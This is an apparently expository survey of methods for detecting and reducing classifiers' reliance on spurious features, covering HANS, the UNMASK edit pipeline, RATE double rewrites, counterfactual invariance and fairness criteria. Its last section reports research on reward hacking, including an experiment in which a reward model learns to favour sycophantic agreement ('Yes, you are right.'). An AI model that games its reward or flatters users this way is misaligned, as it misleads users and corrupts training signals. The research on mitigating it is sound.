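The direction of a classifier's errors is better evidence that it relies on a feature than its score is. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), BERT trained on MultiNLI predicted entailment for 94.7% of the pairs in HANS. Trouble with passives alone would not explain such a consistent preference for one answer. But HANS contains no pairs with low word overlap, so another trait its sentences share, such as being short, might contribute. Testing pairs with the same grammar but fewer shared words would help to separate the effect of overlap from that of other traits.

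HANS scores also vary widely between groups of examples and between training runs. Ravuru and Srivastava trained RoBERTa-base on MultiNLI, and its accuracy on non-entailed pairs was 80.5% for lexical overlap, 40.7% for constituents and 30.2% for subsequences. They trained BERT-base three times, changing only the random seed, and its accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs averaged 9.5% with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* had already reported large differences of this kind between models with similar scores on ordinary test data. One HANS score from one training run is therefore weak evidence about a type of model.

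### Newer models on HANS

Large language models do better. Min and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without giving it any worked examples. It scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MultiNLI, compared with 52% and 84% for their BERT models. GPT-4o still did worse on HANS than on MultiNLI, although HANS has two labels and MultiNLI has three.

Adding an Abstract Meaning Representation of each sentence, a graph of who does what to whom, raised GPT-4o's score on HANS to 87% but lowered its score on MultiNLI to 75%. The graphs exaggerated small differences in wording, so the model predicted non-entailment more often, which helps on HANS but harms accuracy elsewhere. The average score on HANS can therefore rise even if the model doesn't understand the sentences any better, which is a reason to report the entailment and non-entailment halves separately.

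*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions. They did poorly on HANS without examples and much better with even one example in the prompt. The researchers checked whether the training data of two similar models contained text from HANS and found little or none, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. They also noted that developers of large language models rarely publish NLI scores. There is therefore little evidence about the latest models, which may well do better than GPT-4o.

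Newer models fine-tuned on MultiNLI can still have the same weakness as older models. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a Llama model fine-tuned on a small part of MultiNLI labelled 39.2% of the non-entailed HANS pairs correctly, and a Qwen model 45.1%. A training method meant to discourage such shortcuts raised these figures to 47.5% and 50.3%, still no better than guessing between the two labels.

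### How UNMASK finds patterns and edits them out

HANS tests for reliance on word overlap, a feature its creators already suspected. Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline, UNMASK, automates both finding suspect features and testing them. They ran it in five stages on 5,000 training examples from MultiNLI.

First, GPT-4o reads the examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. The code can express patterns that a list of words cannot, such as one sentence being much longer than the other. A small mistake can make the code match the wrong text. For example, a search for the letters "no" would also match "know". So a second language model, Qwen3-32B, compares the code's output with the description and sends faulty code back. Removing duplicates and faulty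 code left 172 of the 625 patterns GPT-4o proposed.

Second, the pipeline tests each pattern's correlation with the labels on 70% of the examples, with a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries, and repeats the test on the other 30%. The odds ratio must be at least 1.5 both times. The pipeline also discards any pattern that matches more than 90% of a label's examples, on the assumption that it is part of what the label means. "The two sentences share more than two words" was kept because it matches only 88.5% of entailments. After merging patterns that tend to occur together, the pipeline keeps the ten with the best combined score for strength, coverage and precision.

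Third, it screens for signs that the classifier relies on the pattern. It checks whether the classifier predicts the pattern's label more often on examples that match the pattern but have a different label than on examples without the pattern. This is a sensitivity test that uses existing texts instead of edited ones, much like the high-overlap pairs from MultiNLI. It can't establish reliance, because the matching examples may also differ from the others in other ways. The screen removed none of the ten patterns for either BERT or RoBERTa.

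Fourth, GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the label. It is told not to replace a listed word with a near-synonym that isn't on the list. The code then checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without seeing the original label, to check that the label still holds. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again, up to a limit.

One published edit changes the hypothesis paired with a premise that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The original hypothesis denies this "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The pair is still a contradiction, and the code no longer finds any of the four patterns it found before. But it misses the negation "cannot", because its list for that pattern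 includes only "can't". The edit therefore removed certain words but left the hypothesis negated, so it tests reliance on those words rather than on negation in general.

Fifth, the pipeline compares the classifier's probabilities for each pair of texts:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text),

where the label is the one that correlates with the pattern. UNMASK counts the classifier as relying on the pattern if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. The edited texts all had this label originally and are supposed to keep it. A fall therefore means that the classifier gives less probability to the right answer once the pattern is gone.

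These edits change the feature, as in an invariance test, but may also change the context to keep the label the same, so they don't quite fit either kind of test. Changing the context makes them usable for necessary features. In the pizza reviews, changing "was delicious" to "wasn't disappointing" removes "delicious" and leaves the review favourable. The classifier that searches for "delicious" would change its prediction, and the one that combines verb and adjective would not.

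### What the edits showed about BERT and RoBERTa

The table lists the ten patterns, the number of edited pairs that entered the test, and BERT's average change in probability over three training runs:

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Change in points | Reliance detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both models |
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both models |
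| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both models |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both models |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both models |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both models |
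| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT only |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

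The verdicts were the same in all three runs. But some of BERT's nine patterns reflect the same shortcut. Three measure word overlap, five mostly detect words such as "no" and "never", and one concerns length. When several patterns occur in the same text, GPT-4o tries to remove them all in one edit, and the resulting fall counts towards each of them. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the figures are upper bounds on each pattern's individual contribution.

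The edit's effect on the probability also varies widely between pairs, which the averages don't show. For the first pattern, the test statistic in one run was −4.84 with 106 pairs, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 30 points, about twice the average fall.

The last row is the pattern with the odds ratio of 10. The test did not detect reliance on it in either model, but this doesn't show that the models don't rely on it. BERT's average fall of 7.4 points is close to the 7.9 for negation words, where the test did detect reliance, but negation words had 421 pairs and this pattern had 27. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that, with 27 pairs, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. An 80% chance at their significance level would require about 120 pairs. They nevertheless think the result fits a real absence of reliance, because the effect is small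 and its confidence interval includes zero. However, a small sample would produce such an interval even if the effect were real.

The three patterns on which only BERT relied are more informative. Both models classified the same edited texts, and RoBERTa's average change was less than 3 points for each pattern. RoBERTa may still have relied on two of them, since its p-values were 0.10 and 0.17 with 75 and 47 pairs. For the third pattern, "there" in the premise and "no" in the hypothesis, its p-value was 0.91.

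### When the edit changes the label after all

If an edit changes the true label by mistake, a good classifier should change its prediction, and the test will count this as reliance on the feature. In the audit, a human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, 50 from MultiNLI and 50 from CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity. Five of the MultiNLI edits and one of the CivilComments edits had changed the true label.

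An error rate of 10% is large enough to matter, given the size of the effects in the table. Suppose a perfect classifier always gives the right label a probability of 1. If one edit in ten turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, the classifier's probability for contradiction falls from 1 to 0 on that pair and stays at 1 on the other nine. The average fall is 10 percentage points, more than BERT's fall for five of the ten patterns. With only 50 pairs in the audit, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

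There are two reasons to think that mislabelled edits don't explain everything. First, the five doubtful NLI edits were mild, such as changing "never" to "rarely", and on a lenient reading all 50 edits kept their label. Second, three patterns affected only BERT. If many of the edits for those patterns had changed the label, RoBERTa, which is more accurate on MultiNLI, should have reacted to them at least as much as BERT did.

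This comparison is uninformative about the six patterns that affected both models, but HANS provides separate evidence for word overlap. BERT wrongly predicts entailment for most of the non-entailed pairs in HANS, which were not edited with a language model. The two tests have different sources of error, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

The audit also provides limited evidence about any one pattern, since the reviewer saw five edits for each. An analyst who wants to rely on a single row of the table should check a larger sample of the edits for that row, mixed with unedited pairs.

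### Why removing sentiment words had no effect

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on two sets of film reviews, IMDB and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2). The statistical filter picked groups of sentiment words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful", with odds ratios averaging about 5. Eight groups on IMDB and five on SST-2 occurred often enough to test. BERT relied on none of them. Its probabilities changed by an average of 0.7 points on IMDB and 0.3 on SST-2.

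They had expected this result, because a review expresses its label through sentiment words. They think it confirms that sentiment models have learned the task rather than surface cues.

The test doesn't support a conclusion that strong. An edited review has to remain favourable, so GPT-4o must leave other praise in place or add some, and BERT can classify the review correctly by recognising that praise. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens (words or pieces of words), and deleting "excellent" from one usually leaves plenty of other evidence. A classifier that only counted positive and negative words could pass this test. Cheng and colleagues had the same problem when they measured the effect of "excellent" in a sentence that also contained "marvelous". Other praise is a less convincing explanation for the results on SST-2, where texts average 19 tokens.

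The null result shows that BERT doesn't need those particular words to recognise the sentiment of these reviews. BERT may still use the words when they are present, and it may misread "not excellent". Checking this would require a sensitivity test, which keeps "excellent" but reverses the sentiment around it. The experiment also used only one training run of one model.

The results for toxic comments are hard to reconcile with Ravuru and Srivastava's explanation. Words like "idiot" and "stupid" express toxicity much as "excellent" expresses praise, so by their reasoning the test should have found no effect. Yet removing these words, along with any other listed patterns in the comment, lowered BERT's probability for the toxic label by 67 points, the largest fall for any pattern in CivilComments. Mislabelled edits can't explain this, because 49 of the 50 edits audited had the correct label.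 The effect of a label-preserving edit therefore seems to depend on how well the classifier recognises the remaining evidence, rather than on whether the feature is irrelevant or necessary.

### Is word overlap independent of the label?

Ravuru and Srivastava contrast sentiment words with word overlap and negation, which they describe as logically independent of the relation between the two sentences. Joshi and colleagues call the same two features necessary. The two papers disagree because they consider different edits. Joshi and colleagues replace shared words with random ones, which usually changes the label, while in UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava accept an edit only if the label stays the same.

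Under UNMASK's rule, every feature will look independent of the label, because the pipeline rejects edits that change the label. Its results therefore can't show whether a feature is irrelevant, but the rejected edits could. If most attempts to remove a pattern fail because the label changes, the pattern is probably necessary for that label. It would be useful to publish the share of attempts that fail for this reason.

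When GPT-4o rewrote entailment examples so that the two sentences shared fewer words, BERT's probability for entailment fell by 15 percentage points on average, although the correct label was supposed to stay the same. Reliance on word overlap could explain the fall, but so could the change in vocabulary. "The performer paid the physician" is harder to connect with a sentence about an actor and a doctor because the reader has to know the synonyms. A control edit could use "performer" and "physician" in both sentences, which would introduce the less common words but keep the overlap high. If BERT's probability for entailment stayed high, unfamiliar vocabulary alone would not explain the fall.

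### Correlations in RewardBench2

Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the first two stages on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores in training to make good answers more likely. Each benchmark item contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

Many surface patterns correlated with which answer was preferred. In the benchmark's safety part, answers that refused a request involving personal information were more likely to be preferred, with an odds ratio of 161. In the mathematics part, the same was true of answers containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step", with an odds ratio of 22.7. In another part, answers of more than 300 words were usually rejected, with an odds ratio of 6.4. In one part, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant.

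The researchers write that the pipeline recovered known biases of reward models, but they did not test any reward model. Their results describe the benchmark and do not show whether a model relies on these patterns. Some of the patterns may not be biases. If a prompt asks for somebody's private details, a refusal may be preferred because it is the right answer, just as a review containing "delicious" is usually favourable because the word expresses praise. The mathematical catchphrase is more likely to be a shortcut, since a wrong solution can also begin with it.

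### Edits that change more than intended

An edit that preserves the label can still change features other than the one under study. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos when it rewrites a text, whatever its instructions. If typos affect the classifier's output and we compare the original with the edited text, we would wrongly attribute their effect to the feature under study. UNMASK makes this comparison, and Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their edits can't hold every other property fixed.

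In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) propose to correct the error by rewriting each text twice. They developed the method for reward models, but it works for any program that turns a text into a number, including a classifier that outputs a label's probability. For a text that has the attribute, the first rewrite removes it and the second puts it back. The analyst then compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, since any typos in the original have disappeared from both.

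To test the method, they took film reviews from IMDB and added typos to the ones that start with a vowel. The first letter of a review should have no effect on its score. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, corrected the typos on the way, and the score rose to −5.6. The second rewrite started with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. The two methods give different estimates of the effect of starting with a vowel:

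- Original minus first rewrite: −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0
- Second rewrite minus first rewrite: −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

As the researchers added more typos, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, and so did the plain difference in average score between reviews that start with a vowel and those that don't. The estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

A second experiment tested whether review length affects the predictions of a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. The researchers selected reviews so that length and favourable sentiment were increasingly correlated. The raw difference in predictions between long and short reviews changed sharply, although the classifier stayed the same. The estimate of length's effect from a single rewrite started near zero and became increasingly negative, while the estimate from two rewrites remained steady.

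A little algebra shows when the correction works. Let W be the attribute, Z everything that rewriting never changes, and ξ everything it might change by accident. Suppose the score is a sum of two parts, R = a(W, Z) + b(ξ). Write ξ₀ for the accidental properties of the original, and ξ₁ and ξ₂ for those of the two rewrites. For a text with the attribute,

original − first rewrite = a(1, Z) − a(0, Z) + b(ξ₀) − b(ξ₁)

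second rewrite − first rewrite = a(1, Z) − a(0, Z) + b(ξ₂) − b(ξ₁).

We want to estimate the effect a(1, Z) − a(0, Z). In the first line, the remaining terms don't cancel if rewriting tends to tidy the text. In the second line, they cancel on average if removing the attribute and restoring it produce the same kinds of accidental change. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under these two assumptions. They present the proof as evidence that the method can work, but don't claim that the assumptions always hold.

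Both assumptions can fail for these features. A model has to invent content to lengthen a text and drop content to shorten it, so the accidental changes differ by direction. Similarly, reducing word overlap may bring in rarer words, while restoring it may only require copying. The assumption that the score is a sum is doubtful for probabilities, because they can't go above 1. The same typo might lower the probability by 20 points in an uncertain case and by almost nothing in a clear one. Using log-odds instead should help, though it won't remove real interactions between words, such as "not" and an adjective. Someone still has to check that both rewrites have the intended label.

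Anyone running an edit test can check the edits on their own classifier by rewriting each text twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back. If rewriting changed nothing else, the final text would score the same as the original. Reber and colleagues found that the scores shifted when they did this with the sentiment of a set of dialogues. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60.

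Several leading reward models showed a much smaller bias towards long answers when measured with double rewrites than with the plain difference in scores. Developers had designed one model to have less of this bias than an earlier one, but the improvement was smaller than it seemed, because the plain comparison had overstated the earlier model's bias.

Reber and colleagues also estimate the effect of removing an attribute separately from the effect of adding it, since the two can differ substantially. UNMASK only removes patterns. It shows that BERT's probability for contradiction falls when GPT-4o removes the negation words from a contradiction. To test whether adding a negation word makes BERT wrongly predict contradiction, we would have to add one to pairs with other labels without changing the correct label, for example by replacing "asleep" with "not awake".

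## Checking predictions against an attribute without editing texts

Replacing one food with another in a review is easy, but reversing the tone of a long text without changing anything else is hard. Many datasets record an attribute of each text, such as a star rating, a film's genre or the hospital a note came from, so we can compare a classifier's predictions for texts with different values of that attribute without editing the texts.

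Choosing which predictions to compare is hard because even a good classifier's predictions can differ with the attribute. If people like pizza more than sushi, a good sentiment classifier will call a larger share of the pizza reviews favourable. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) worked out which differences can occur when a classifier ignores the attribute. These depend on whether the label caused the text or the text caused the label.

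### Three parts of a text

Let X be the text, Y its true label, f the classifier and Z an attribute that should not influence the prediction. X(z) is the text that would have existed if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. The classifier is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for practically every text and every pair of values z and z′.

In one of their examples, a classifier predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful, and the attribute is the review's sentiment. They divide the text into three parts:

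- The part that Z does not affect, which we can call W. The topic of the review may belong here.
- The part that does not affect the label. If readers don't care whether a review says "Great shoes!" or "Bad shoes!", those adjectives belong here.
- The part that Z affects and that in turn affects the label. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful.

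When the label causes the text, the label does not affect the second part, and both Z and the label affect the third.

Veitch and colleagues prove that a classifier is invariant to Z exactly when its prediction depends only on W, at least if Z takes discrete values, such as genres. If W is statistically independent of Z, any prediction based only on W is too. We can check in ordinary data whether predictions are independent of Z, without working out which words belong to W.

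### Deriving the independence conditions

To see whether W is independent of Z, we follow the paths between them in the causal graph. Two variables can be associated because one causes the other through a chain, or because they share a cause. Holding the intermediate variable or the shared cause fixed removes the association. But the causes of a shared effect are independent until we hold the effect fixed. For example, if a review has many helpful votes and we learn that it isn't detailed, some other cause of votes becomes more likely.

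Suppose first that the label causes the text, as when a reviewer settles on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it. In this graph the label is the only link between Z and W, whether Z and the label are associated through confounding or through selection. Among texts with the same label, W therefore carries no information about Z, and an invariant classifier must satisfy

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y,

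where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "among texts with the same value of".

Now suppose that the text causes the label, and that Z and the label are confounded. Readers vote on a review after reading it, and people who review books may be more upbeat, while people who buy books may vote more often. The label is now a shared effect of W and the product type. As long as we don't hold the label fixed, W and Z are independent, so the condition is

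f(X) ⊥ Z.

Holding the label fixed would create an association between product type and detail. Among reviews with many votes, those of product types that attract fewer votes are more likely to be detailed, since the product type contributed less to their vote count.

The third case is selection in data where the text causes the label. Suppose a dataset includes only reviews that are favourable or have many votes. Z and the label both affect inclusion, so collecting only the included reviews links Z to W through the label. Holding the label fixed breaks that link but can create another, because W and the part of the text that Z affects both influence the label.

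To rule this out, Veitch and colleagues assume that the association is purely spurious, meaning that once we know W and Z, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. Under this assumption, the condition is again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

| How the data arose | Condition on an invariant classifier |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text | Independence from Z given the label |
| The text causes the label; confounding, no selection | Plain independence from Z |
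| The text causes the label; selection, no confounding; purely spurious association | Independence from Z given the label |

The theorem gives no condition for data in which the text causes the label and both confounding and selection are present.

### How a sound classifier can fail the wrong test

Suppose we have 1,000 texts, half of them positive and half with the attribute Z. The label and Z agree in 70% of the texts, and the classifier is 90% accurate in every cell:

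| Label | Z | Texts | Predicted positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Yes | 350 | 315 |
| Positive | No | 150 | 135 |
| Negative | Yes | 150 | 15 |
| Negative | No | 350 | 35 |

The classifier predicts a positive label for 90% of the positive texts and 10% of the negative texts, with or without Z, so the gap given the label is 0. If we ignore the label, it predicts a positive label for 330 of the 500 texts with Z (0.66) and 170 of the 500 without (0.34), so the plain gap is 0.32.

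If the label caused these texts, the first comparison is the right one and the classifier passes. An analyst who used the second would reject a classifier that is equally accurate with and without the attribute. Whenever the gap given the label is 0, the plain gap equals

[P(f = 1 | Y = 1) − P(f = 1 | Y = 0)] · [P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)],

which here is 0.8 × 0.4. A perfect classifier would do even worse, with a plain gap of 0.4. To close it, the classifier would have to mislabel at least 200 of the 1,000 texts.

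The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose there are 1,000 reviews, half of them detailed and half favourable, and the two properties are unrelated. Readers find 90% of the detailed favourable reviews helpful, 50% of the reviews with only one of the two properties, and 10% of the rest. Sentiment is related to helpfulness here only because favourable reviews are more often about books. A classifier that predicts "helpful" for every detailed review ignores sentiment, and its plain gap is 0. But it finds 225 of the 350 helpful favourable reviews (64%) and 125 of the 150 helpful unfavourable ones (83%), so the gap given the label is 0.19. The counts of label and attribute are the same as in the table above, so we can't use them to decide which test to use.

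In the pizza reviews, the attribute is the food and the label is the sentiment:

| Classifier | Plain gap | Gap given the label |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for "pizza" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Searches for "delicious" | 0.42 | 0 |
| Combines verb and adjective | 0.60 | 0 |

The gap given the label agrees with the edit test, in which only the first classifier's output changed when the food was changed. The test given the label works here because the grammar generates the sentiment first and then the wording from the sentiment alone. Eisenstein's equation instead has the text produce the sentiment, which seems to call for the plain test. But reviewers' tastes affect both the adjective and the food, so W is itself associated with Z. The graphs in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* exclude this association, and the paper's discussion calls that exclusion its main limitation.

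Small gaps may be due to chance. With 90% accuracy and groups of 350 and 150 texts that share a label, the standard error of the gap between the groups is about 3 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Which came first, the text or the label

In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) suggest using the order in which people produced the text and the label to work out which caused the other. The one that existed first is usually the cause, provided that people produced the other in response to it. For example, an annotator might have chosen a different label if the text had been different, but changing the label afterwards would not have changed the text.

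| Label | What came first | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Intent of a message, as stated by its writer beforehand | The intent | Label |
| Intent of a message, as judged by someone else | The message | Text |
| A personal attribute of the author | The attribute | Label |
| NLI label, when workers write a hypothesis to fit it | The label | Label |
| Helpful votes on a review | The review | Text |
| Product category of a review | The category | Label |

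The last two rows can describe the same review, so we have to determine the direction separately for each label. The direction can also differ between datasets for the same task. In the question-answering dataset SQuAD, workers read a passage and wrote questions about it, while in Natural Questions the questions were search queries and the answers were added later.

With star ratings, it is harder to tell whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. Jin and colleagues treat the sentiment as the cause, because an opinion led the reviewer to write the review. Lyu and Jin (2023), in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, point out that a reviewer may also describe an experience first, weigh the good and bad points, and only then decide on a rating. The text is also the cause if an outside annotator supplies the label by guessing what the reviewer felt.

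Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to infer whether a review's text had caused its star rating or the rating had caused the text. They relied on the peak-end rule, a psychological finding that people who judge an experience quickly give most weight to its most intense moment and its end. They scored the sentiment of each sentence from 1 to 5, then predicted the rating in two ways, first as the average score of all sentences and then as the average score of the most extreme sentence and the last one. If the actual rating was closer to the average of all sentences, they concluded that the text had caused the rating, and otherwise that the rating had caused the text.

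One four-star review praises a casino bar for four sentences and ends with a complaint about getting only one dipping sauce. The average over all sentences is 3.9 and the peak-end average is 3.1, so they classified the text as the cause. The results for three collections were mixed:

| Reviews | Number | Text causes rating | Rating causes text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 34,851 | 56% | 44% |
| Amazon | 2,582 | 54% | 46% |
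| Apps | 9,696 | 39% | 61% |

These percentages are uncertain because the researchers could not ask reviewers how they wrote their reviews, they left out reviews with fewer than five sentences, and someone who writes first may still choose a rating by the peak-end rule. But the study makes it hard to claim that all reviews have the same direction. In a collection that mixes both directions, an invariant classifier may not satisfy either independence exactly.

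When both readings are defensible, it makes sense to calculate both gaps. A classifier with a large gap in both comparisons, such as the one that searches for "pizza", fails whichever reading is right. If only one gap is large, whether the classifier fails depends on the causal direction. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) recommends that people who collect data record the causal direction of each example, so that later users would not have to guess it.

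### Training a classifier to satisfy the condition

Veitch and colleagues also use the independence conditions in training. They add a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two distributions differ. To calculate it, we take a function, average it over each distribution and compare the averages. The MMD is the largest difference that any function in a chosen family of smooth functions can produce. With the family they use, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. The two penalties are

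plain penalty = MMD( P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1) )

penalty given the label = Σ_y MMD( P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = y), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = y) ).

Training then minimises the usual prediction error plus λ times the penalty, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The second formula needs enough texts for each label, which is a problem when the label is a continuous number. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) offers a measure of dependence given the label that does not require splitting the data by label.

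The first experiment used BERT to predict whether Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery had a high rating. The researchers assigned Z at random and marked its value by adding a suffix to very common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" when Z was 1. They then sampled the reviews so that the label and Z agreed only 30% of the time. Swapping the suffixes gives an exact counterfactual for every review, which is almost never possible with real attributes.

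They treated the score as the cause of the text, so the matching penalty was the one conditioned on the label. It cut the share of predictions that flipped after a swap to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% for the best result with the plain penalty. A strong enough plain penalty could also make the predictions stable, but accuracy then fell very low.

The second experiment used real sentiment as the attribute, approximated by the star rating. To test the classifiers, the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives from two fixed lists. When the label was the number of helpful votes, the plain penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. When the label was whether the product belonged in the clothing category, the penalty conditioned on the label reduced sensitivity, while the plain penalty increased it compared with using no penalty.

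This is good evidence that the choice of penalty matters, although the researchers created the conditions themselves. In the helpfulness data, they produced the association by requiring different numbers of votes for favourable and unfavourable reviews. The adjective swaps also test only a small part of how a text varies with sentiment.

They also applied the penalty given the label to negation in MultiNLI, where it raised accuracy on the group of examples where the model was least accurate. Full invariance would be the wrong goal for negation, and the penalty doesn't require it. A perfect classifier uses negation and still satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, because it makes the same prediction for all texts with the same label.

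### Why passing does not prove invariance

A classifier must satisfy the right independence condition to be invariant, but satisfying it is not enough, because changes to individual predictions can cancel out within a group.

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example that can easily be adapted to the pizza reviews. Suppose a classifier predicts a positive label if a review either is about pizza or has an even number of words, but not both. If half of the reviews for each combination of food and sentiment have an even number of words, the classifier calls half of the reviews in every group positive, so both gaps are 0. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" flips every prediction, because it changes the food but not the number of words.

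They prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often a binary prediction flips. Accuracy does limit it, because each flip means a wrong prediction before or after the change of food. A classifier that is 90% accurate on both the original and the edited texts can flip on at most 20% of them. The classifier in the example is right only half the time, so this limit does not constrain it.

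Veitch and colleagues also caution that the attribute may affect predictions at values that don't appear in the data, and that the graph may omit a common cause of the attribute and the text. They regard this as a basic limitation of working without counterfactual texts. An edit test, even on a small sample, is therefore a useful further check on a classifier that passes.

Exact invariance may also be too strict a requirement. Fawkes and Evans show that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that the attribute does not affect. If the attribute affects all of them, the function has to be constant. A writer's dialect may well affect every measurable feature of a text, in which case an exactly invariant classifier would give every text the same label. The share of predictions that flip is therefore more useful than a yes-or-no test of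 invariance.

### The same conditions in research on fairness

When Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance of the prediction is called counterfactual fairness, independence of the prediction from Z is called demographic parity, and independence given the label is called equalized odds. A classifier cannot satisfy all the usual group criteria at once, except in unusual cases such as perfect accuracy or equal rates of the label in every group. Veitch and colleagues suggest that the causal structure could be used to choose between the criteria, but leave open whether that is ethically sound.

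Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, extend the idea to a third criterion, calibration, which requires the label to be equally common in each group among people with the same prediction. They took a dataset on income, simulated a protected attribute and biased the data in three ways. For each, they built a counterfactually fair classifier and measured how far it was from meeting each criterion:

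| Source of the bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the recorded label | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection by label and attribute | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection by input and attribute | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

Each classifier comes close to zero on one criterion and fails the other two. The third row also matters for text, because if an editor chose reviews for their wording and subject, without regard to the label, neither of the two gaps calculated earlier would be the right test.

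Anthis and Veitch go further than the earlier theorem and claim that, in each setting, meeting the matching criterion is equivalent to being counterfactually fair. This claim assumes faithfulness, which rules out causal effects that cancel exactly, as they do in the example with the even number of words. The assumption is reasonable for a classifier trained without a penalty, because such cancellation would be a coincidence. It is harder to defend after training with a penalty, because any solution that makes the groups look alike lowers the penalty, including one in which the effects cancel.

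### Penalties for reward models

Since 2025, researchers have applied these ideas to reward models. To train one, developers ask people to choose between two answers to the same prompt, then adjust the model so that it scores the chosen answer higher. If people tended to choose longer answers, the model may learn to reward length itself.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds an MMD penalty to this training. The method sorts answers into bins by length or another attribute and penalises differences in the model's output between every pair of bins. The paper's causal graph implies the plain penalty, because people read the answers before choosing. The paper also tests a version that compares chosen answers only with other chosen answers and rejected answers only with other rejected ones, which corresponds to the penalty given the label.

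One experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen answer in 80% of the pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. They trained a reward model on these pairs, used it to train a language model, and generated 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of the prompts. The plain penalty reduced this to 62.64%, and the penalty given the label reduced it to 19.78%. The measure is lenient, because a prompt with the phrase in 49 of its 50 answers would not count.

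The plain penalty did worse, although it was the one the graph implied, probably because the direction of causation in the experiment differed from the one in the graph. The researchers added the phrase after they knew which answer was better, so better answers had the phrase more often. A sound reward model would therefore score answers with the phrase higher on average. The plain penalty discourages this, just as the plain test rejects the classifier with a gap of 0.32.

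In other experiments, neither version was always better. Wang and colleagues altered three sets of reviews so that all the positive ones mentioned a particular concept, such as food. On Yelp reviews, the penalty conditioned on the label reduced the measured bias for "price" from 18.88 to 0.52 and raised accuracy. On film reviews, it also reduced the bias, but average accuracy fell from about 74% to about 59%. A model closer to guessing usually looks less biased, so this reduction may not be a real improvement. The plain penalty reduced bias less on the film reviews but raised accuracy to about 88%. It also gave the best overall result in a test for demographic discrimination, scoring 0.058, compared with 0.084 for the other version and 0.121 for the ordinary reward model.

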